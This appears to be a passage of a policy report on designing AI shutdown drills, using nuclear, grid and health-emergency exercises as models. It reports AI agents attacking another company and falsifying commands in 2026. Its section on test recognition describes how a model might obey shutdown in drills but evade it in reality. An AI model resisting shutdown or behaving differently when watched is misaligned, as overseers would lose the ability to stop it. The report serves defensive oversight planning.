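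Under the 2013 guideline, an error in any of the listed entries on the notification form made the whole notification a failure, even if the authorities had all the information they needed to protect the public. A new edition has applied since January 2025, according to NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance*. It incorporates later rulings, listed in NRC's *Archived FAQs*, on drill scoring, automated notifications and retracted emergencies. Scores from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable.

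An invented plant with 120 opportunities over two years shows how the calculation works.

| Task | Opportunities | Correct and on time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifications | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Notifications | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| Protective recommendations | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Notifications of recommendations | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Total | 120 | 110 | 91.7% |

This plant passes, although four of its ten recommendations to the public were wrong or late. With three more failures, it would score 107 out of 120, or 89.2%, and the NRC would oversee its corrective actions more closely. Below 70%, the NRC would have to get involved in those corrections itself.

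A plant at 89.2% could also raise its score by scheduling more drills. Another 20 successes without a failure would bring it to 127 out of 140, or 90.7%. The NRC considered limiting how many opportunities a plant could count, but decided that it wanted plants with falling scores to practice more. That makes sense if staff are out of practice, but less sense if the extra drills consist of easy notifications while the recommendations remain poor.

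The 90% threshold has a weak statistical basis. The NRC used inspection reports from 1994 to 1997, assumed ten opportunities per exercise, and counted a task as successful if the inspectors had reported no problem with it. It found 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96%. It then used the square root of that percentage, about 9.7 points, as the standard deviation, subtracted it from the average, and rounded the result from 87% up to 90%. The NRC acknowledges that the method lacked rigour.

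The usual formula for a proportion gives a much smaller spread, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for a plant with 120 independent opportunities and a true success rate of 96%. A score of 92% would be unusually low for that plant, but it would not bring extra oversight. The NRC cautions in its guidance on programme reviews that indicator thresholds are not meant to separate adequate programmes from inadequate ones.

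### What a near-perfect score means

In March 2020, NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* claimed that every NRC performance indicator had improved over the previous 20 years. The NRC has since cited plants' strong emergency preparedness as a reason to inspect them less. Neither statement includes an average drill score, so the 96% estimate from the 1990s is still the clearest industry-wide figure behind the indicator.

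There is some evidence that the score is useful. The NRC compared drill data from 70 plants with its own judgements of their emergency preparedness, and the plants with poor results were generally those where it already thought preparedness was getting worse. But inspection reports may have influenced both the drill data and the judgements, so this was not a fully independent check.

The NRC also foresaw that a plant could send the same small team to every exercise and coach it through "dress rehearsals" before the scored one. It therefore added a second indicator, under which at least 80% of key emergency staff should take part in drills. Some inspectors thought this was too lenient. At a plant with 100 key staff, 20 could miss every scored drill without triggering extra oversight, and one of them might be on duty during a real emergency.

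Training on the scored tasks is legitimate, because staff would have to do the same tasks in an emergency. A high score is good evidence that the people who took part can classify and report the kinds of events they have practised. It is much weaker evidence that they can control damage, protect workers and assess accidents, which the NRC considers important but leaves out of the score.

The NRC tries to keep exercises from becoming too familiar. Under its 2016 rules, scenarios had to differ sufficiently from those of the previous two years, and players had to "earn" information by looking for it. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-029* (2026) replaced those rules in July. Under the new procedure, the NRC may ask for another exercise if a plant has recently used much of the same scenario with the same staff. A plant can also lose credit for a task if an organiser prompts a player.

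Real emergencies barely affect the score because they are rare. A plant that succeeds in all 118 of its drill tasks, then misclassifies its only real emergency and notifies the authorities late, would still score 98.3%. Anyone checking whether real responses go worse than drills would have to separate the two sets of results.

### Who checks the plant's own marks

Each plant scores itself, and NRC inspectors watch its official exercise, held every two years. They keep their observations confidential until the plant has completed its review and senior managers have seen the conclusions. If the inspectors saw a mistake that the plant's evaluators missed, they investigate whether the review was deficient. The procedure doesn't record how often this happens.

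This would be the most valuable part of the system for AI providers to copy. In a drill with a hidden harmless run, outside evaluators could wait for the company to report a complete halt, then read its review before revealing the run. This would test whether the company catches on its own a false confirmation like the one OpenAI gave on 23 July 2026.

The NRC is reducing its reactor inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes the largest changes to reactor oversight since 2000, including a cut of about 38% in safety inspection resources. Three emergency preparedness inspections, including the one that evaluates drills, will happen every two years instead of every year. The NRC says its oversight will remain rigorous and independent, and its staff cited improved industry performance in a paper to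 the commissioners.

Spending fewer hours on inspections that rarely find anything is reasonable, but it leaves fewer chances to discover that the plants' self-reported scores are wrong, and those scores are part of the evidence of good performance. The biennial exercise still has a budget of 80 to 85 inspector hours, which limits this risk.

Plants will also gain more control over the mock attacks that test their security. The NRC will still choose the targets, the routes of attack and the attackers' capabilities, but a plant may write the detailed scenario. After the current three-year cycle, inspectors will observe a single exercise run by the plant, without the mock attackers and equipment that the NRC now provides. An AI developer with that much control over a drill could leave out the systems it was least able to stop. A regulator could prevent this by choosing which models, servers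 and internal runs the drill covers, and still let the company write the rest of the script.

### GridEx and its hundreds of players

Nuclear drills mostly involve one plant and the authorities around it, while the GridEx exercise involves much of the North American electricity industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has run GridEx through its information-sharing centre every two years since November 2011.

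The latest edition, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA (2025), the association of publicly owned utilities. SecurityWeek (2025) attributes part of the growth to new ways of taking part, and reports a 70% increase among small and medium-sized participants. Organisers of an AI shutdown drill could offer a similar choice, so that a small hosting company might join only the notification test while a large developer also practises the decision to halt.

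For the first two days, GridEx uses what NERC calls distributed play, in which staff respond from their own organisations using their own plans. The scenario involved a coordinated attack by a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) adds that it included a sporting event, drones and military threats. In the design described on SANS's *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*, a central control team fed injects to the players in sequence, and one objective was to use backup communications when the usual systems failed.

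Distributed play, with people in separate places, tests whether they can work out whom to call and get through, which a meeting can't do. An AI exercise that splits the evidence between companies or cuts off their usual communication channel would therefore work best with each company in its own office.

GridEx does not provide a model for scoring. APPA (2026) says NERC's report, published on 2 March 2026, includes the scenario, participation figures, observations and recommendations, but does not mention response times. A common scoring system would be difficult with more than 370 participants, since a small local utility and a regional grid operator have very different jobs. Five or six AI developers could agree on one more easily.

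### Recommendations that return

Two of the GridEx VIII recommendations concern communication. Under the first, military installations and their industry partners would build a shared, up-to-date picture of defence sites' electricity needs, according to *Energy under threat, NERC says*, ThreatBeat's reprint of NERC's announcement. The second calls for better communication between reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. Reliability coordinators oversee the grid across whole regions and can give orders to utilities in an emergency. The council is a group of industry leaders that works with the government.

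Communication was also a main theme in 2021. After GridEx VI, NERC recommended that electricity companies and natural gas suppliers coordinate more closely, both in routine operations and in emergencies (*Operational Communication, Collaboration and Coordination Key to Industry Success during an Event*). The same general problem recurred four years later between different organisations.

Despite the repetition, utilities may have acted on the earlier advice by improving their links with gas suppliers, then found another weakness when a new scenario involved the military. Or the gas problem may have remained, and the 2025 scenario may have done little to test it. To tell these explanations apart, NERC would have to include a similar gas emergency in both exercises and compare the results.

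AI organisers could plan for this from the start by repeating one inject in every drill and changing the others. If a company took 50 minutes to reach a rival's duty officer in the first drill and 15 in the second, the repeated inject would show the improvement. Organisers would need more than one good result, though. The NRC tells its inspectors that a single success, perhaps by one well-drilled team, does not necessarily mean a plant has fixed a problem.

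### A score sheet for an AI shutdown drill

A joint AI drill could use six entries. Four cover the halt, from the evidence to the confirmed stop, and two cover mistakes that a fast halt can cause.

| Entry | What to measure | Exercise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classification | Share of test cases, dangerous and harmless, that duty staff place at the agreed severity level within the time limit | Functional |
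| Time to notify | From classification until the person with standing authority at the last provider acknowledges the warning | Functional |
| Time to decide | From each provider's acknowledgement until it orders or refuses a halt | Functional, without notice |
| Time to confirmed stop | From the order until an independent check finds no copy within the agreed scope still running | Live |
| False halts | Share of harmless cases in which staff order a halt, and unnecessary halts in normal operation | Functional, plus operating records |
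| Safe restart | Whether an independent reviewer confirmed that the cause was gone, and whether the problem returned | Functional for the decision, live for the restart |

Without the live entries, a provider could look much faster than it is. Suppose the slowest provider in a drill takes 12 minutes to classify the danger, 14 to receive and acknowledge the warning, 25 to decide and 95 to stop every copy. A functional exercise would measure only the first 51 of those 146 minutes, missing about two-thirds of the delay.

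The entries should stay separate, unlike the tasks in the nuclear indicator, because a provider could pass five of the six and still have a dangerous model running. For each timed entry, the group should report the slowest provider's result.

A few large drills supply far too few cases for a reliable percentage score. If a company holds eight drills in two years, a duty team that classifies 90% of emergencies correctly has a 43% chance of making no mistakes, so a perfect score would mean little. Nuclear plants get more data by also scoring short training sessions for each shift. An AI company with six duty teams could give each team five short cases every quarter, which would produce 240 classifications over two years.

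A company could score well on false halts by never stopping anything, so evaluators should read that score together with the dangerous cases that staff missed. The nuclear industry has had a similar argument about emergency reactor shutdowns, known as scrams. The NRC counts unplanned scrams, including manual ones, and some industry representatives warned that this could make operators hesitate to shut down when they should. The NRC tried a replacement indicator for six months but kept the original because the new one would probably have missed some shutdowns.

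In one case in the NRC's archive of scoring questions, operators were reducing power for planned maintenance and intended to shut the reactor down at 25% power. At 28%, a report from the plant led them to expect an equipment failure, so they shut the reactor down immediately. The problem turned out to be minor, and the NRC ruled that the shutdown still counted as unplanned.

A single precautionary scram has few consequences, because extra oversight begins only above three unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation. AI providers could likewise record every unnecessary halt but review the system only when the rate is high. A service that ran all year and stopped unnecessarily four times would have a rate of 3.2 per 7,000 hours, just above that threshold. Evaluators should judge each halt by what staff knew at the time, so that staff don't learn to wait for certainty before stopping a system.

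The NRC also counts scrams with complications, such as trouble supplying emergency power or cooling water after the reactor stops. An AI drill could record whether the halt cut off a safety-critical customer or erased evidence that investigators needed. These complications belong under safe restart because they affect when and how a provider can restart its model.

Evaluators also need to keep watching after the restart. Evaluators who stopped as soon as the service returned would have scored OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026 as a success.

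## Why performance in an exercise may not predict a real emergency

A company can do well in every shutdown drill and still respond badly when a model actually escapes control. Health services rehearse for bombings, storms and epidemics, but very few of the many published studies of these exercises compare an exercise with a later emergency.

### What studies of exercises measure

In 2017 Skryabina led a scoping review of about 85 studies of health-emergency exercises. Participants often felt better prepared afterwards and understood their own and their partners' roles more clearly. Organisations found gaps in their plans. But only a few studies measured the effects on later work or in a real emergency, so it was unclear whether the benefits lasted.

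Later reviews have not filled this gap. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, 2023) searched 16,766 records and kept 29 papers. These papers most often judged an exercise by questionnaires, debriefing sessions or an exam taken afterwards. An exam can show that a nurse knows the evacuation plan, but not that the hospital would empty in time. Mahdi and colleagues call simulation an excellent tool for improving disaster response, but establishing that would require the more rigorous evaluation they also ask for. Another review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, covers 15 studies, ten of which describe a single exercise.

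*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that large emergencies are too rare for researchers to make much use of statistics to find out which preparations lead to a good response. The problem is worse for AI shutdowns, because there is no known case of several providers jointly halting their systems to compare with a drill.

Countries that had held joint exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*. But participants in the exercises the paper describes rated them lowest for identifying key gaps, which is what matters most in a shutdown drill.

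An exercise can also be useful for training even if it measures performance poorly. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* that cheap simulations can teach many of the same skills as full-scale exercises, including teamwork and decision-making. AI companies could therefore train their duty staff without stopping any models, but they would still need a live drill to find out how long a model takes to stop.

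### A bombing two months after the rehearsals

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment. Health staff in the area had held two exercises that March. The first, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to an imagined bombing and shooting that caused 187 casualties at Manchester airport.

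*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the Manchester attack. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups differed clearly on only one of 18 main measures. Those who had taken part in an exercise rated their personal training more highly, at 3.61 on average against 3.06. The groups rated their own performance on the night almost the same, at 4.06 and 3.94.

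Interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders suggest that the exercises helped more than these ratings show. One doctor had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for head injuries. Staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply. The hospitals followed a new plan for distributing casualties, and one interviewee said they would not have dared to use it without Exercise Socrates. A better plan helps everyone on duty, including those who never rehearsed it, so a comparison between the two groups could miss much of the benefit.

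Skryabina and colleagues relied on what staff said about themselves and did not compare measured treatment times or patient outcomes, so calling their results "strong objective evidence" is too generous. Three of the researchers had worked for the department that delivered the exercises, though not on the delivery teams.

The type of exercise seems to have mattered. Of the people who attended Socrates, 86% said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% for the Elsa tabletop. The groups were small and overlapped, but the result supports using real procedures where possible.

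Conditions in Manchester were also unusually favourable. The attack came within about two months of the exercise, resembled it and called for the same plan. One participant, who had panicked until finding a card listing the required actions, did not know whether the training would have worked after six months. AI companies change their models and software often, so controls practised in a drill may no longer exist when an emergency happens.

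### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 FEMA brought up to 300 emergency officials together in Louisiana for an eight-day exercise about an imaginary storm, Hurricane Pam. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2006), a hearing record, describes a scenario in which a slow-moving hurricane pushes water over the levees that protect New Orleans from flooding and leaves most of the city under 10 to 20 feet of water. In the scenario, more than a million people evacuate and as many as 60,000 die.

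Hurricane Katrina struck 13 months after the exercise. The planners had foreseen overcrowded shelters short of food and water, thousands of people trapped by flooding, and hospitals running out of generator fuel. Two days before landfall, FEMA warned in a briefing that Katrina's effects would exceed the exercise's projections. Officials remembered the exercise and compared the storm to it, but they had far too little time left to finish the plans.

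Louisiana asked for the Hurricane Pam exercise in August 2000, and FEMA later cut the budget. To save money, the state left out how to evacuate people before the storm and what to do if the levees broke rather than overflowed, as they did during Hurricane Katrina. Organisers of an AI drill could make the same mistake by leaving out a partner's cloud to save money.

The follow-up was slow too. Organisers postponed a session planned for September 2004, and the important workshops did not resume until late July 2005, about a month before Katrina. According to the Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, the draft plans were still incomplete when the storm hit, but some officials successfully used ideas from them. The Louisiana National Guard, for example, applied what it had learned about distributing food and water, and the state health department used methods from the exercise to assess rescued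 people.

### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of Britain's readiness for pandemic influenza. It was mainly a functional exercise, with many participants working from their usual offices. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, says organisers set the exercise in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people.

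The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and services for handling the dead all lacked spare capacity. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness* (Thornton, Iannotti and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 70% and 90% of participants still agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim. Both results can be true because the aim was to assess preparedness, which the exercise could do even if preparedness was poor. A satisfaction score from an AI drill would similarly provide little evidence of whether the companies could stop their models.

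The government's response began quickly and then slowed. A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 but did not mention the exercise's main conclusion, and it never met again. Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board that March. The board's work plan left out three ideas the ministers had raised, including keeping non-essential workers at home. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, partly because the government had moved resources to Brexit planning, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018, told the inquiry he had found the board's existence reassuring.

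| | Hurricane Pam, 2004 | Exercise Cygnus, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Flooded city, overcrowded shelters, hospitals without fuel | Too little spare capacity in hospitals, social care and services for the dead |
| Acted on | Some plans for distributing supplies and assessing rescued people | A board and a programme of work, which fell behind and then stopped for a year |
| Left out of the exercise | Evacuation before landfall, broken levees | Stopping the disease in its first weeks, any disease other than influenza |

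Cygnus began in the seventh week of its simulated pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. No UK exercise before COVID-19 tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. RAND's robot scenario had the same weakness because it skipped a week.

Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, was smaller than Exercise Cygnus but closer to Covid-19. Health officials imagined an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus, and discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people. They listed 12 actions, but the health department never assigned them to anyone, and it did not complete two of the most relevant, a briefing on South Korea and a plan for quarantine. Nobody in the department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how to stop a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

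The United States had a similar warning but far less time to act on it than British officials, who had more than three years. During Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise on 13 to 16 August 2019, officials responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that began in China. According to Thornton and colleagues, its findings included confusion about which federal agency was in charge and too little capacity to produce protective equipment. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, reported that the government did little about many of the lessons. The World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 pandemic seven months after the exercise, which was enough time to decide which agency would lead but probably not to build factories.

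These cases suggest that a drill can predict failure better than success, so an unrepaired failure should count for more than a pass. Staff who cannot find a phone number in a calm rehearsal probably won't find it in an emergency unless someone fixes the list. Even if they do find it in rehearsal, the real emergency may bring a problem that the rehearsal omitted.

According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the Covid Inquiry wants governments to publish their findings within three months of a pandemic exercise and an action plan within six. AI companies would need shorter deadlines, because by then they may have replaced the models they tested. They could name one person to repair each fault and set a date to test the repair.

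### Whether players choose as companies would

Strategy games pose a different problem because researchers use them to study what people would choose rather than how well they carry out a task. Repeating a game with new players shows whether its result is stable. Researchers also need to know what real decision-makers do in a comparable situation to judge whether that result is valid.

No team in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising accepted an offer to delay its most advanced AI for safety reasons. Even if a team had received that offer in every session and the sessions were independent, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation applies only to similar players under the same rules, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a real company would be to refuse.

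In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which a reader of the game's results might not have expected. This is only a partial check on the game, because a company recovering from a public failure is in a different position from a team about to win a race. The game may still be right about the final stage of a race, which nobody has observed. Organisers can use it to find reasons why a pause might fail, but not to forecast how often one would.

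### Why a firm may halt only in the drill

A simple model shows how a well-run drill could mislead even if every participant answered honestly. Five firms learn that their models may share a dangerous flaw. Each must decide whether to halt before it knows what the others will do. For one of these firms:

- c is the cost of halting;
- g is the extra loss if it halts and at least one rival carries on, because customers leave;
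- r is the probability that the alarm is real;
- L is the harm it avoids if the alarm is real and all five halt;
- q is its belief that all four rivals will halt.

The harm still happens if even one firm carries on. A firm's expected gain from halting, compared with carrying on, is as follows.

| | All four rivals halt | At least one carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The firm halts | rL − c | −c − g |
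| The firm carries on | 0 | 0 |

Halting is worthwhile if q(rL − c) − (1 − q)(c + g) is greater than zero, or equivalently if

q > (c + g) / (rL + g).

Suppose c = 10, g = 20 and L = 100. In a drill, the organisers say that the alarm is real, so r = 1 and the threshold is 30/120, or 0.25. In an emergency with only a one-in-five chance that the alarm is real, r = 0.2 and the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. If each of the four rivals independently halts with probability 0.9, the firm's belief q that all four will halt is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Because this is above the first threshold but below the second, the firm halts in the drill but carries on in the emergency.

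Neither doubt alone would keep the firm from halting. If it were certain that its rivals would halt, it would expect to gain 20 − 10 = 10 from halting, even if it still doubted the alarm. If it were certain that the alarm was real, a 0.66 chance that the others would halt would be more than enough for it to halt too. A firm may therefore halt in a drill that removes one of these doubts but keep running in a real emergency, when it has both.

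In a tabletop exercise, the losses are also imaginary. If players treat c and g as zero, the threshold is zero too, and they will agree to halt if they see any chance that the others will.

The rivals' 0.9 may come from earlier drills. If they face the same costs and the same doubtful alarm, they will make the same calculation, and all five firms will carry on. If each firm were sure the others would halt, all five would halt and be better off. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies' conditional pause pledges have the same weakness.

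Several changes would bring the firm back above its threshold in the doubtful emergency.

| Change | Threshold | Belief q | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.66 | Carry on |
| Further checks raise r from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Halt |
| A compensation scheme cuts g from 20 to 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Halt |
| Each rival's probability of halting rises from 0.9 to 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.81 | Halt |

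Regular joint drills could help with the last of these if they gave the firms good reason to trust one another, but they would do harm if that trust disappeared in the first doubtful emergency.

In the model so far, a firm gains nothing by staying on while the others stop. In practice it might win their customers. If that gain exceeds rL − c, the firm will stay on even when it is sure that everyone else will stop. The gain would have to exceed 90 with a certain alarm, but only 10 with the doubtful one. The firm would need to face a penalty or a government order, because more trust would not solve this problem.

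L also counts only the harm to the firm, while much of the damage might fall on other people. If the firm bore only half of the damage, so that L = 50, the threshold in the drill would be 0.43 and it would still halt. With the doubtful alarm, the threshold would be 1, and the firm would not halt however confident it was in its rivals.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption that a halt is useless unless every provider joins is extreme. It fits a flaw that attackers could exploit in any model still running, but not an attack by one company's own agents, like the one in July 2026. A drill for that kind of attack is therefore less likely to mislead.

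### Notice, stand-ins and easy scenarios

When staff know the date of a drill, they can read the plan the night before and keep their phones charged. A company can also put its best people on duty. Suppose each of five companies has six duty teams, which would take 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 and 90 minutes to order a halt. In an announced drill, every company might use its fastest team, and all five would order a halt within 10 minutes. On a random night, there is a 60% chance that at least one company has its slowest team on duty, in which case it would take 90 minutes for all five to order a halt.

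Skryabina and colleagues cite a mass vaccination exercise in Philadelphia that staff did not expect as evidence that practice under pressure reveals errors that discussions miss. The leaders of AI companies could agree in advance to a three-month period in which a drill might happen at any hour, so that it would still surprise the staff on duty.

Senior executives may send junior colleagues to play them in an exercise. A stand-in doesn't have to explain the lost revenue to investors, and so may order a shutdown more quickly than the real chief executive would. A stand-in could also be slower, if they are afraid to commit an absent boss. Organisers could measure the difference by giving both people the same case separately. Companies could avoid much of the problem by giving the duty officer standing authority to order a shutdown, so that the same junior person decides in the drill and in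 an emergency.

Organisers have reasons to make a scenario easy, because they need the exercise to finish on time and senior guests may dislike failing. In 2015 Scotland tested its pandemic plans in a series of tabletop exercises called Silver Swan, for which the organisers chose "case numbers that were largely manageable". In a survey afterwards, 90% of respondents said the exercise had mainly or completely met its objectives. The exercise could show whether the plans worked under moderate pressure, but not how they would fail.

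In an easy AI scenario, the first message would identify the faulty model, every communication channel would work, and the model would stop on command. Organisers who want a harder scenario could keep adding affected systems until some part of the response fails. They would then learn a limit, such as how many simultaneous alarms a duty team can handle, which is more useful than knowing that the team passed.

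### Fear of blame

Tabletop exercises are meant to be free of blame. In a real emergency, an engineer may fear losing his or her job for taking a service offline by mistake, and the exercise won't show how long that fear would delay the shutdown order. A company could reduce this difference by promising in writing not to punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm, and by keeping the promise when one happens.

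After an exercise, fear of being sued may keep a company from reporting failures plainly. The US National Academies list concerns about liability among the barriers to useful reports on exercises and emergencies. A company's lawyers could worry that a written finding such as "the kill switch failed" would help someone sue after an accident, and they might ask for softer wording. The engineers who have to repair the switch might then not see how serious the fault was.

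The British government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper had published a leaked copy. In June it had told Parliament that publishing such reports was not in the national interest. Because of this secrecy, organisations such as the Royal College of Nursing and private care homes could not learn from the findings. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn until 2022 that Exercise Alice had taken place. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

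AI companies have a better case for some secrecy, but they could share the full findings with the other participants and publish the response times and the number of unrepaired faults. Outsiders could then see whether the companies were making progress, without being told about any particular switch or engineer.

### Models that may recognise a test

Most exercises describe the AI system in a script instead of running one. Even in a live drill, the model that engineers stop is probably behaving well, so a successful shutdown doesn't show that the command would work on a model that resists, which is when it may matter most.

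A capable model might also notice that it is in a drill. The word "exercise" in a file, an unusual time of day or a harmless task unlike real work could reveal the drill. The model might then obey the order to stop, even though it would evade the same order in a real emergency. The falsified commands of July 2026 show that agents can respond to being scored, but they don't show that any model has pretended to accept a shutdown.

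Organisers can keep messages about the drill out of any system the model can read. They can also compare the model's behaviour in drills with its behaviour in ordinary stops, which engineers regularly make for maintenance or to free up computers. If a model saves copies of its work elsewhere during maintenance stops but never during drills, it may be telling the two apart. A model that behaves the same way in both could still act differently when it has more to lose.

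The safest shutdown design does not depend on the model's cooperation. Engineers can cut off its credentials, network and power from outside, then check the hardware for activity. A drill of those controls is better evidence of how a real shutdown would go than a drill that instructs the model to stop, but only if the model cannot access the controls.

### Faults that a drill can still find

Drills are still useful despite these objections, because they can expose faults that don't depend on whether the players believe in the emergency, how brave they are, or what they think of their rivals. Examples include a wrong phone number, an order that nobody has authority to give, and a switch that nobody has connected.

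Exercises have a good record of finding such problems. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* lists unclear leadership and weak communication among the faults exercises commonly reveal. In Manchester, one interviewee said staff had "ironed out a few very basic, easy to fix niggles" beforehand and could concentrate on getting blood to patients.

A drill can also set a lower limit on response time. If a company needs two hours to stop its models after a month's notice, with its best engineers ready and a clear alarm, it is unlikely to be much faster in a confusing emergency on a Sunday night. However, the drill gives little indication of how much slower it might be. Similarly, high scores in nuclear drills give little indication of how well plant staff would perform tasks they have not practised.

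Four changes to the design would answer different objections.

| Change | Objection it answers | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | Staff prepare for the date, or a company puts its fastest team on duty | Staff may guess that an alarm is a drill |
| Real decision-makers | Stand-ins have different authority and less to lose | An executive still risks no revenue in a simulated halt |
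| Ambiguous alarms | Players treat every alarm as real, or the scenario is too easy | Firms may still trust rivals more than they would in an emergency |
| Live partial halts | Nobody has tested the switch, and halting costs nothing | A larger halt may fail, cost more or provoke resistance from a model |

Exercises can address the halting model most directly by using ambiguous alarms. If security staff think only one alarm in five would be real, organisers can make four of every five test cases harmless. Players should receive the evidence in pieces and decide how much more to collect before they act. Each company should also privately write down how likely it thinks the others are to halt. Organisers can then compare those estimates with the actual decisions to find out whether the group is close to the point at which everyone waits.

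A live drill won't show what a company would do with billions of dollars at stake. Halting 1% of live traffic for ten minutes puts some money at risk, but a company that accepts that loss may refuse one a thousand times larger. The participating companies could watch for signs of reluctance, such as a company asking to leave its most profitable service out of every live drill. That would give the others a reason to lower their estimate of the probability that it would comply in a real emergency.

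Making all four changes at once would be risky. Staff confused by an unexpected alarm might stop more than the organisers intended, and a hospital could lose a service it needs. Companies could start with training runs, which serve no customers, and put a hard technical limit on what the drill can switch off. They could add a small share of public traffic once the limit has held in several surprise drills and safety-critical customers have a tested backup.
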